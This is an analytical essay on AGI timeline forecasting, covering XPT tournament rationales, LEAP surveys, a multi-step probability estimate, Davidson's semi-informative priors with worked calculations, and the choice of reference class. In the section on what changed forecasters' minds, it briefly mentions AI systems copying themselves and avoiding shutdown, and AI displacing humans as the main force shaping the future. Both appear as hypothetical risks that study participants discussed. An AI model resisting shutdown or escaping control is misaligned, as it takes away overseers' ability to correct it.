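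Team 341 also noted that AI researchers' expected wait for human-level AI fell by eight years between surveys in 2016 and 2022. Six of those eight years were just the time between the surveys. The researchers' median date moved only from 2061 to 2059, which is weak evidence that progress had surprised them.

Team 344 was more specific. In one passage, it wrote that machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought several recent systems very unlikely by 2022. In another, it cited a forecasting contest on Hypermind, apparently the one Steinhardt had paid for, in which forecasters underestimated progress on most benchmarks. No other quoted passage about AI's early successes mentions scored forecasts.

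Teams cited driverless cars on both sides of the argument. Team 343 used them to show that the last part of a problem can take most of the work, while team 341 listed autonomous driving among the fields where AI had made breakthroughs. Both descriptions were reasonable in 2022, when a few cities had driverless taxis and most people had never seen one. Which precedents a team chose therefore depended partly on what it counted as a technology's arrival.

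Neither post quotes a team on powered flight, AlphaFold or smartphones. Team 337 brings up COVID-19 when mentioning the fragility of supply chains. When discussing defences against biological weapons, team 342 mentions vaccines and warns that producing them at scale takes time. Neither team mentions that the COVID-19 vaccines had arrived much sooner than most forecasters expected, although the first doses had come less than two years before the tournament.

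Most of the teams that distrusted optimistic dates relied on AI's own record. Only two made broader claims. Team 337 wrote that past predictions about present technology had usually been too optimistic, though it added that this was "not always the case", and team 341 wrote that experts typically expect their own field to develop too quickly. Flight and the vaccines are relevant to those broader claims, but they are a weaker reply to someone who distrusts AI forecasts because earlier ones failed. AI milestones that arrived sooner than forecast are a better reply, and three of the nine teams had already cited them.

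Forecasters can cite a milestone without giving it much weight. Team 343 acknowledged that AI for particular tasks had progressed much faster than many experts predicted, but added that such AI "is not the same as AGI". A forecaster who accepts that distinction can be surprised by every new model without changing their date for AGI.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, described the same difficulty. In remarks that a reader quotes under Hadshar's post, he says many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was "the same kind of hype" that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He could see why people who followed AI through news headlines would think this, because an industry rarely switches quickly from overstating its progress to understating it, but he believed AI had done so. Although this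 is one participant's recollection, it suggests that suspicion of hype influenced more people than the quoted passages show.

### What the omissions can show

The zero in the last column doesn't mean that no forecaster considered early arrivals. The count covers only the passages that Hadshar selected from summaries of longer discussions. One reader put the full tournament report at 754 pages. A forecaster might also have remembered the vaccines and raised her probability of AGI without writing down why.

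In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls that many notes in the discussions seemed hastily written and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Another participant, commenting elsewhere, estimated that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. With so few people writing, whether an argument appeared in a team's summary could depend on one person.

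The omission may still be informative. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive rationales, so people who expected AGI soon had an incentive to use their best arguments. If many of them had thought the vaccines or AlphaFold strongly supported their view, those cases would probably appear in at least one quoted passage. Either they didn't think of these cases or they found recent AI models, which were examples of the technology they were forecasting, more persuasive.

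Citing more early arrivals might not have changed the forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, but a few people with extreme dates could have caused that by moving towards the rest. Among the AI specialists it rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them.

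### Which past technologies later panelists mentioned

LEAP has produced far more text than the XPT extracts. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of rationales from its first three surveys, including more than 460,000 by experts. The average expert rationale was only 92 words long, which leaves little room for a comparison with aviation or vaccines. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts.

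One LEAP question asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 32% chance, and the public 22%, that AI would be at least as important as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The survey's designers chose these precedents, which concern the size of AI's impact. The Industrial Revolution took most of a century, so a panelist who ranks AI beside it isn't saying that AI will arrive sooner than forecast.

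LEAP repeated this question in the spring of 2026, in the survey that also asked about AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute says the panel also considered which factors would enable or block AGI. A panelist can answer that fully by discussing chips, data, electricity and regulation. A reader can learn a great deal from such an answer about the panelist's inside view of AGI without learning which past technologies she would compare it with.

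Precedents were more prominent in a survey on the economic effects of AI, published in 2026. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast economic growth and productivity, then explained their answers. Some predicted the size and duration of AI's effect by comparing it with the information-technology boom of the late 1990s, when productivity grew faster for several years before returning to its usual pace. The same respondents often expected delays too. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and one economist expected the gains from that hidden investment to appear only by 2050.

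Superforecasters relied on history more than any other group. Only they gave the past trend as their leading reason for their forecasts of both economic growth and total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. This is the outside view Kahneman recommended, with a long statistical series as the reference class. But long averages of economic growth smooth out the effects of individual inventions, so a forecaster who starts from them doesn't have to decide whether AI resembles flight or fusion.

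The difference in reasoning had little effect on the short-range forecasts. The median superforecaster, economist and AI specialist all expected the American economy to be growing by 2.5% a year in 2030. People can therefore give different reasons for the same number, which is another problem with inferring a forecaster's assumptions from the precedents she mentions. These were forecasts of growth, not AGI, so the survey shows only how similar groups use precedents on a related question.

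### Why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected a long wait

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed both kinds of precedent before making their forecast. Allyn-Feuer also had first-hand experience with an early arrival, having correctly expected COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020. Sanders reports winning about $4,200 in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, apparently the XPT.

One group of AGI forecasters opens a section on their approach to forecasting with experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible shortly before engineers achieved them. They argue that proving a technology won't arrive requires ruling out every way of building it, including ways nobody has thought of. In 1920, a *New York Times* editorial dismissed space rockets because a vacuum offers nothing to push against, overlooking that a rocket pushes against the burned fuel it expels.

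They then list technologies that experts wrongly thought were about to arrive, including commercial hydrogen cars, flying cars, drone delivery and moon bases. Clarke provides examples for both lists. He collected other experts' mistaken denials, but in his own timetable of future inventions he predicted fusion power, planetary colonies and weather control by dates that passed without them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count only about four of his predictions for the period up to 2020 as roughly accurate, and say two of those came true well behind schedule.

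Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological development to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. A traveller may find a new path when every known one is blocked, or meet a boulder further along a path that looked clear. They conclude that forecasters shouldn't assume a single route to a technology, and should avoid extreme confidence unless they have a good argument, such as one based on a law of physics. They treat both the early and late cases as reasons for caution, and neither list as a reason to forecast an earlier or later date for AGI.

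Their forecast instead comes from ten things that they think must happen by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
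| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying these gives the probability that all ten happen:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

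The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.1%, so the estimate would stay very low even if nothing interrupted progress. The requirements for robots and low cost come from the paper's demanding definition of transformative AGI. The same framework gives a much higher chance of an AGI that is expensive or can't do physical work.

The lowest probability in the table, 16%, is based on an argument from physics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less efficient than brains and that hardware will improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. Because AGI might need much less or much more computation than a brain, they allow for a factor of 10,000 in either direction. If this step were certain, their final probability would be 2.5%.

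Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To reach 10% overall, the steps would have to average about 79% each, and to reach 50%, about 93%. They defend the method by saying that their steps don't assume a particular design and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. They expect, for instance, that a world with working AGI algorithms would build chip factories far faster than we do today. But they also think early progress would create new obstacles, because such a world would face more risk of war and strict regulation.

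The COVID-19 vaccines show how this method can go wrong. A forecaster in May 2020 might have listed ten steps from a candidate vaccine to mass distribution, given each a 70% chance of happening in time, and multiplied these to get less than 3%. But several vaccines were in development, companies carried out many of the steps at once, and the same public money sped up most of them. A forecaster who had fully allowed for this would have given the later steps much higher probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know they need to make this adjustment, so the dispute is over whether they made it large enough.

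Their more detailed evidence is also mostly about late technologies. After praising AI's rapid progress at Go, image recognition and protein structures, they examine four tasks that AI had not mastered: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a microscopic worm. The worm has only 302 neurons, and the leaders of one project had hoped to simulate it by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. Nearly a decade after 2014, the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. This is a real failure, but the authors picked all four tasks because they were unsolved, so we can't use them to judge how often AI progress disappoints.

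The same is true of the 31 predictions about self-driving cars that they collected, dating from 1940 to 2023. They grade 27 as too optimistic, including seven from Elon Musk, and the other four as not yet settled. They assume that many of the forecasters meant cars in widespread use or on sale to the public, and acknowledge that some of the predictions might otherwise count as true because of pilot taxi services. The list is strong evidence about promises of driverless cars, but it covers only that one technology.

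### Malcolm Murray and the choice of base rate

Malcolm Murray, a superforecaster who works on AI risk, published the essay *A Superforecaster's View on AGI* in March 2025. A blog post about it, *Superforcasting the future of AI* (2025), describes his distinction between input and output definitions of AGI. An input definition lists the mental tasks a system must be able to perform. An output definition, as the blogger understands Murray, concerns the system's effect on the economy.

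The relevant base rate depends on how AGI is defined. Past benchmark results are a reasonable guide under an input definition, but forecasts that use an output definition also need evidence of how long businesses took to adopt technologies such as electricity and computers.

Murray wants forecasters to start with a base rate and then work through the factors that might change it. He contrasts this with the bare predictions that have always been common in AI, and gives two examples in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*. He says the field's founders predicted in the 1950s that they would solve AGI in a summer. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be able to do their work within five years. Murray observes that ten years later, AI was better at only a small part of the job.

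In both examples, people expected too much too soon, though the older one has been exaggerated in retellings. The researchers who proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more problems, which is much less than solving AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use the Hinton example. Sceptics evidently reuse the same few cases, just as Ord, Russell and Yudkowsky did with their stories about flight and nuclear energy.

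Murray's examples support his conclusion that confident predictions about AI deserve little trust, but they don't show that careful forecasters will avoid being too pessimistic. The superforecasters who predicted when COVID-19 vaccines would arrive used roughly the approach he recommends, and their median date was still almost a year too late.

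## Whether counting early arrivals would have changed AGI forecasts

None of the quoted XPT teams cited a technology outside AI that had arrived early. The three calculations below estimate roughly how much difference it would have made if they had. Some of the inputs are invented, so the calculations illustrate the size of the effect and don't predict when AGI will arrive.

### The XPT's dates

The table shows the XPT medians that Hadshar reports for the tournament's two AGI questions: when a single system would pass the organisers' four tests for "advanced AI", and whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

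| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

About 30 superforecasters answered each question. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the Bostrom question, so the specialists' figures are rough.

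The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much as if they did. Superforecasters gave only a 3.8% chance that the world's annual output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They gave a 3% chance of this happening by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. The survey didn't reward accuracy, which may explain some of the inconsistency. A correction that moves a date by a few years is small compared with these differences.

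### Illustrative calculation 1: averaging timing ratios

Counting from 2022, the experts expected advanced AI to take 24 years, and the superforecasters expected it to take 38. Suppose the superforecasters started from the experts' date and moved it later only because they distrusted hype. Their correction would then be 38 ÷ 24, or 1.58, which assumes that technologies take 58% longer than experts expect.

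Suppose also that this figure came from a set of past technologies with no early arrivals in it. We can then replace a share *w* of the set with technologies that took half the forecast wait. That is roughly how long the COVID-19 vaccines took by most specialists' forecasts, and how long AlphaFold2 took by AlQuraishi's extrapolation. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, which gives their geometric mean, produces a new wait:

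new wait = 24 × 1.58^(1 − *w*) × 0.5^*w*

| Share of early arrivals | Average timing ratio | Date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 2060 |
| One in ten | 1.41 | 2056 |
| One in four | 1.19 | 2050 |
| Two in five | 1.00 | 2046 |
| One in two | 0.89 | 2043 |

If one technology in ten arrives early, the superforecasters' date moves by only four years. About 40% of the technologies would have to arrive early to cancel the correction.

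The scored sets of forecasts don't establish which of these shares is right, because no broad set shows how many of its technologies came early. At most 45% of the technologies on Kahn and Wiener's list could have come early, which rules out only the last row. A forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have used one in ten or one in four, but either would have been a guess. Assuming that none came early would have been harder to defend, since solar power alone had beaten thousands of projections.

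The calculation probably overstates the effect. Hadshar lists many reasons unrelated to hype that the teams gave for later dates, including a shortage of training data, the need for new breakthroughs, and the risk that war, recession or regulation would interrupt research. If hype explains a factor of only 1.26 and these other reasons explain another 1.26 (which multiply to 1.58), then replacing one case in four gives 2052 instead of 2050. Three of the nine teams had cited AI results that came early, so their members' dates may already have included some of this adjustment.

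### Illustrative calculation 2: the chance of a very early date

A few very early arrivals hardly change a median forecast, but they can multiply the probability of arrival in the next few years. Suppose one technology in twenty arrives in less than a third of the forecast time. The experts forecast a 24-year wait for advanced AI, so the chance of it arriving within eight years, by 2030, would be about 5%. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 3%.

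The comparison shows only the scale of the effect, because the questions differ. Bostrom might require more than four tests before calling a system AGI, or take a year or two to decide.

The participants' forecasts for advanced AI already allowed for such a surprise. A 90% range leaves 5% on each side, so the experts gave about a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2029, seven years into their median wait of 24 years. The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance by 2035, 13 years into their median wait of 38 years. In both cases, that is about a third of the median wait. A superforecaster who accepted the one-in-twenty assumption would therefore have had no reason to change her range unless she also adopted the experts' median.

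The one-in-twenty figure is invented. Ratios below a third occur, as with solar costs and AI's gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody knows how common they are. This uncertainty matters more here than in the first calculation. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030 might ignore a 1% chance and act on a 5% chance, but would probably do the same things whether the median was 2056 or 2060.

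### Illustrative calculation 3: years of effort so far

The third calculation uses no forecasts of AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when someone should expect AGI if all they knew was how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort had gone into it, and that no one had succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and treated each year since then as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

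The usual way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After 66 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 68. But in 1956, before any research had begun, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures, until the starting chance is believable. He calls this starting chance the first-trial probability, *p*. For a *p* of 1/300, he needs one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, or in general 1/*p* − 1 failures. After *n* real failures as well, the record contains 1/*p* + *n* trials and one success, so:

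chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

chance of failure next year = (1/*p* − 1 + *n*) ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

To find the chance of failing *m* years in a row, we multiply the chances of failure for each year. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (1/*p* − 1 + *n*) ÷ (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in *m* years:

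P = *m* ÷ (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

For a forecast made in 2022 about 2050, *n* is 66 and *m* is 28.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 2.6% |
| 1/300 | 7.1% |
| 1/100 | 14.5% |
| 1/30 | 22.8% |

No value of *p* gives more than 28 ÷ 94, or 29.8%. A high *p* implies that AGI should have been easy, but 66 years of failure are strong evidence against that.

Davidson prefers a *p* between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. The superforecasters' 20.5% for 2050 would need a *p* of about 1/44, which is above that range, so adopting this calculation would have lowered their forecast. The experts' 45.5% is above the ceiling, so they must have relied on something besides the length of the search, such as what AI systems could already do.

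At least one XPT team, Team 341, quoted Davidson's combined estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of his model, gives about 11% by 2050.

### Why flight barely raises the result

Davidson looked for *p* in four reference classes. The last column applies the formula above to his values.

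| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 7.1% or 19.6% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 14.5%, or below 7.1% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 12.6% |
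| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 10.6% |

He thinks the most informative class is technologies that a field is trying to build, and he lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. If *p* is 1/*N*, the median wait is *N* − 1 years, so a median of 75 years implies a *p* of 1/76. His cautious value is about a quarter of that, partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that are still trying.

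The length of time the work took matters here, not whether it beat anyone's forecast. Flight arrived in one twenty-fifth of the time Wilbur Wright said he expected, but 104 years after Cayley's drawing of an aeroplane. Adding 104 years to a list with a median of 75 would lower *p* or leave it the same. Other famous early arrivals took less time, but the chance of AGI by 2050 would stay below the ceiling even if every technology had taken as little time as the fastest of them.

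| Technology | Years of work | Implied *p* | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, from Cayley's drawing | 104 | 1/105 | 14.1% |
| Protein structure prediction | About 50 | 1/51 | 19.4% |
| mRNA vaccines, from the 1990 mouse experiments | 30 | 1/31 | 22.6% |
| Nuclear chain reaction, from Szilard's idea | 9 | 1/10 | 27.2% |

The length of these waits depends on when we say serious work began. Flight took only four years if the count starts in 1899, when the Wrights took up the problem. For AGI, Davidson also tries a start in 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain may use. By 2022, 22 years had passed without AGI since that date, and the ceiling for 2050 rises to 28 ÷ 50, or 56%.

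Flight might not belong in Davidson's most informative class. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, limits the class to technologies that a large proportion of experts think will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think may be possible within decades. Flight in 1901 could well have failed that test, given how many eminent scientists dismissed it. Requiring experts to think a technology is possible excludes the cases that Yudkowsky and Ord used to show that experts can be wrong.

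With a *p* of 1/100, the 102 failed years by 1901 only halve the formula's annual chance of flight, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 202. That drop is far too small to justify Newcomb's confidence. But a forecaster using the formula would not have predicted the Wrights' success either. The formula gives flight a 1% chance within two years and a 20% chance within fifty, because it does not account for better gliders or lighter engines.

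Likewise, AI's long history is weaker evidence against AGI than some XPT teams assumed. With a *p* of 1/300, the chance of success in 28 years is 8.6% before any failures and 7.1% after 66 failures. Davidson concludes that the failures so far can't justify a very low probability of AGI, so anyone who gives one must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that there is no clear "first trial" and that its probability would be no guide to later trials anyway. The assumption of a constant chance is unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but when both versions were set to give the same chance of success in the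 first hundred years, they agreed to within a factor of two after about fifty years. So the result depends mainly on *p*, and the reader is right that *p* is a judgement, not a measurement.

### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

A year of AI research should probably count for more when ten thousand people work on it than when fifty do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He takes 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and estimates 11% for AI. At those rates, each calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a normal field.

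With a *p* of 1/300, multiplying both *n* and *m* by 2.5 raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 7.1% to about 13%. The ceiling stays at 29.8% because the past years of failure also count for more. In Davidson's own figures, which run to 2036, the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%.

Davidson's third definition counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run as a trial. This gives a central estimate of 15% for the probability of AGI by 2036. The estimate is higher partly because computing was becoming cheaper while companies were spending more on it. Another reason is that he gives half the weight to a start date much later than 1956. That later date is when a training run first used as much computing power as he estimates a human brain uses in two weeks. Under this definition, the number of future trials depends on a forecast of spending. Davidson's low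 assumption was that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his high assumption was $100 billion.

The XPT superforecasters had badly underestimated this spending, and Hadshar shows how much such forecasts can matter. Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, had built a model, based partly on comparisons with the brain, that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Cotra's own inputs gave about a 46% chance of this by 2050. Replacing some of them with the superforecasters' medians lowered the chance to about 20% and moved the median date to around 2080. This change is larger than the one in any row of the first calculation. Forecasters could have applied the lesson of solar power here by asking whether they were again underestimating investment.

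### What did change forecasters' minds

Debating had little effect in the XPT. Superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question drew closer together during the tournament, while the spread among the five AI specialists' answers roughly tripled.

The Forecasting Research Institute then organised a smaller, more focused debate about the danger from AI rather than the date of AGI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants read background material, argued online and by video, and learned to summarise one another's views well.

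The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Some of that change had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The two groups mostly agreed about when AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

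Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded them, but they said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The history of aviation might not have persuaded people who think this way either. The participants are not typical forecasters, though, because the organisers chose them for disagreeing strongly.

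New AI systems seem to have changed forecasts more than arguments have. The XPT teams' reasons for earlier dates relied heavily on recent progress. Team 344 cited the state of the art in language models, and team 341 listed advances in vision, speech, translation and robotics. The clearest change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. In the first calculation, the superforecasters' date moves that far only if early arrivals make up more than a third of the set.

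LEAP's panelists also expected more from AI in 2026 than in 2025 when they compared its impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium". The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages, with the experts' and superforecasters' figures covering the 264 who answered both times:

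| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The rise was modest and far from universal. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters changed most. The level they most often thought likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

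The institute's summary doesn't give a cause for the rise. AI systems had beaten several of the panel's forecasts in the meantime, so the panelists were most likely responding to that progress, but they could also have been responding to AI companies' revenue or to one another.

In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so overall the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2047.

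The experts' figure is close to the 45.5% chance they gave in 2022 that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' figure has about doubled from 20.5%. These comparisons are rough because the panels and definitions differ. But the superforecasters, who had most distrusted claims about AI in 2022, no longer expect AGI later than the experts do. This change came during four years in which AI repeatedly progressed faster than forecast.

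### Whether anyone can choose a fair reference class

Enthusiasts can compare AGI to the Wrights' aeroplane and sceptics can compare it to the flying car, and both can choose the starting date and the measure of success. Some critics conclude that history can support any forecast, and that forecasters should study the technology itself. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, for example, physicists could calculate from the masses of atomic nuclei roughly how much energy splitting uranium would release, which they couldn't have learned from the history of chemical explosives. But they couldn't calculate from those masses when someone would build a bomb, and AGI forecasters are trying to predict a date.

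In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics began from the slow pace at which the world usually changes, while the worried group began from what happened to large mammals when humans reached new continents. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups still hadn't agreed on a reference class.

Davidson uses several reference classes and publishes the weight he gives each, so that critics can substitute their own. For the class of technologies that fields are trying to build, his cautious value gives AGI a 7% chance by 2050 and his optimistic value gives 20%, so the choice affects the forecast, but within limits. Davidson says that his choices are subjective, that reviewers suggested other classes, and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

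Publishing the weights also lets forecasters update them according to how well each class predicted the past. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave equal weight to a *p* of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The probability of 64 years without AGI is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. Multiplying the equal weights by these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. An enthusiast can still start with the most favourable class, but has to accept that it made 64 years without AGI unlikely. The same rule takes less weight from the classes sceptics favour, because a class that implies AGI is nearly impossible fits any number of failures until someone builds it.

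The other answer is to extend trends instead of using reference classes. Davidson says his method adds little where forecasters can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Extending trends has also done well in forecasts scored for accuracy, including those from the XPT.

A trend-based AGI forecast might extend METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If the May 2026 estimate of 3.1 hours doubles every seven months, in line with the long-run trend, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours in late 2029 and a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2031. Both dates are far earlier than either group's median for AGI. They are only two years apart, although one task is twelve times as long as the other, because a twelvefold increase takes fewer than four doublings.

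But METR's trend covers only software tasks that people can set and mark, while LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster who relies on the trend still has to judge whether AI will improve at teaching, management and law in the same way as it has at programming, and can't determine that from a record of past software tasks.
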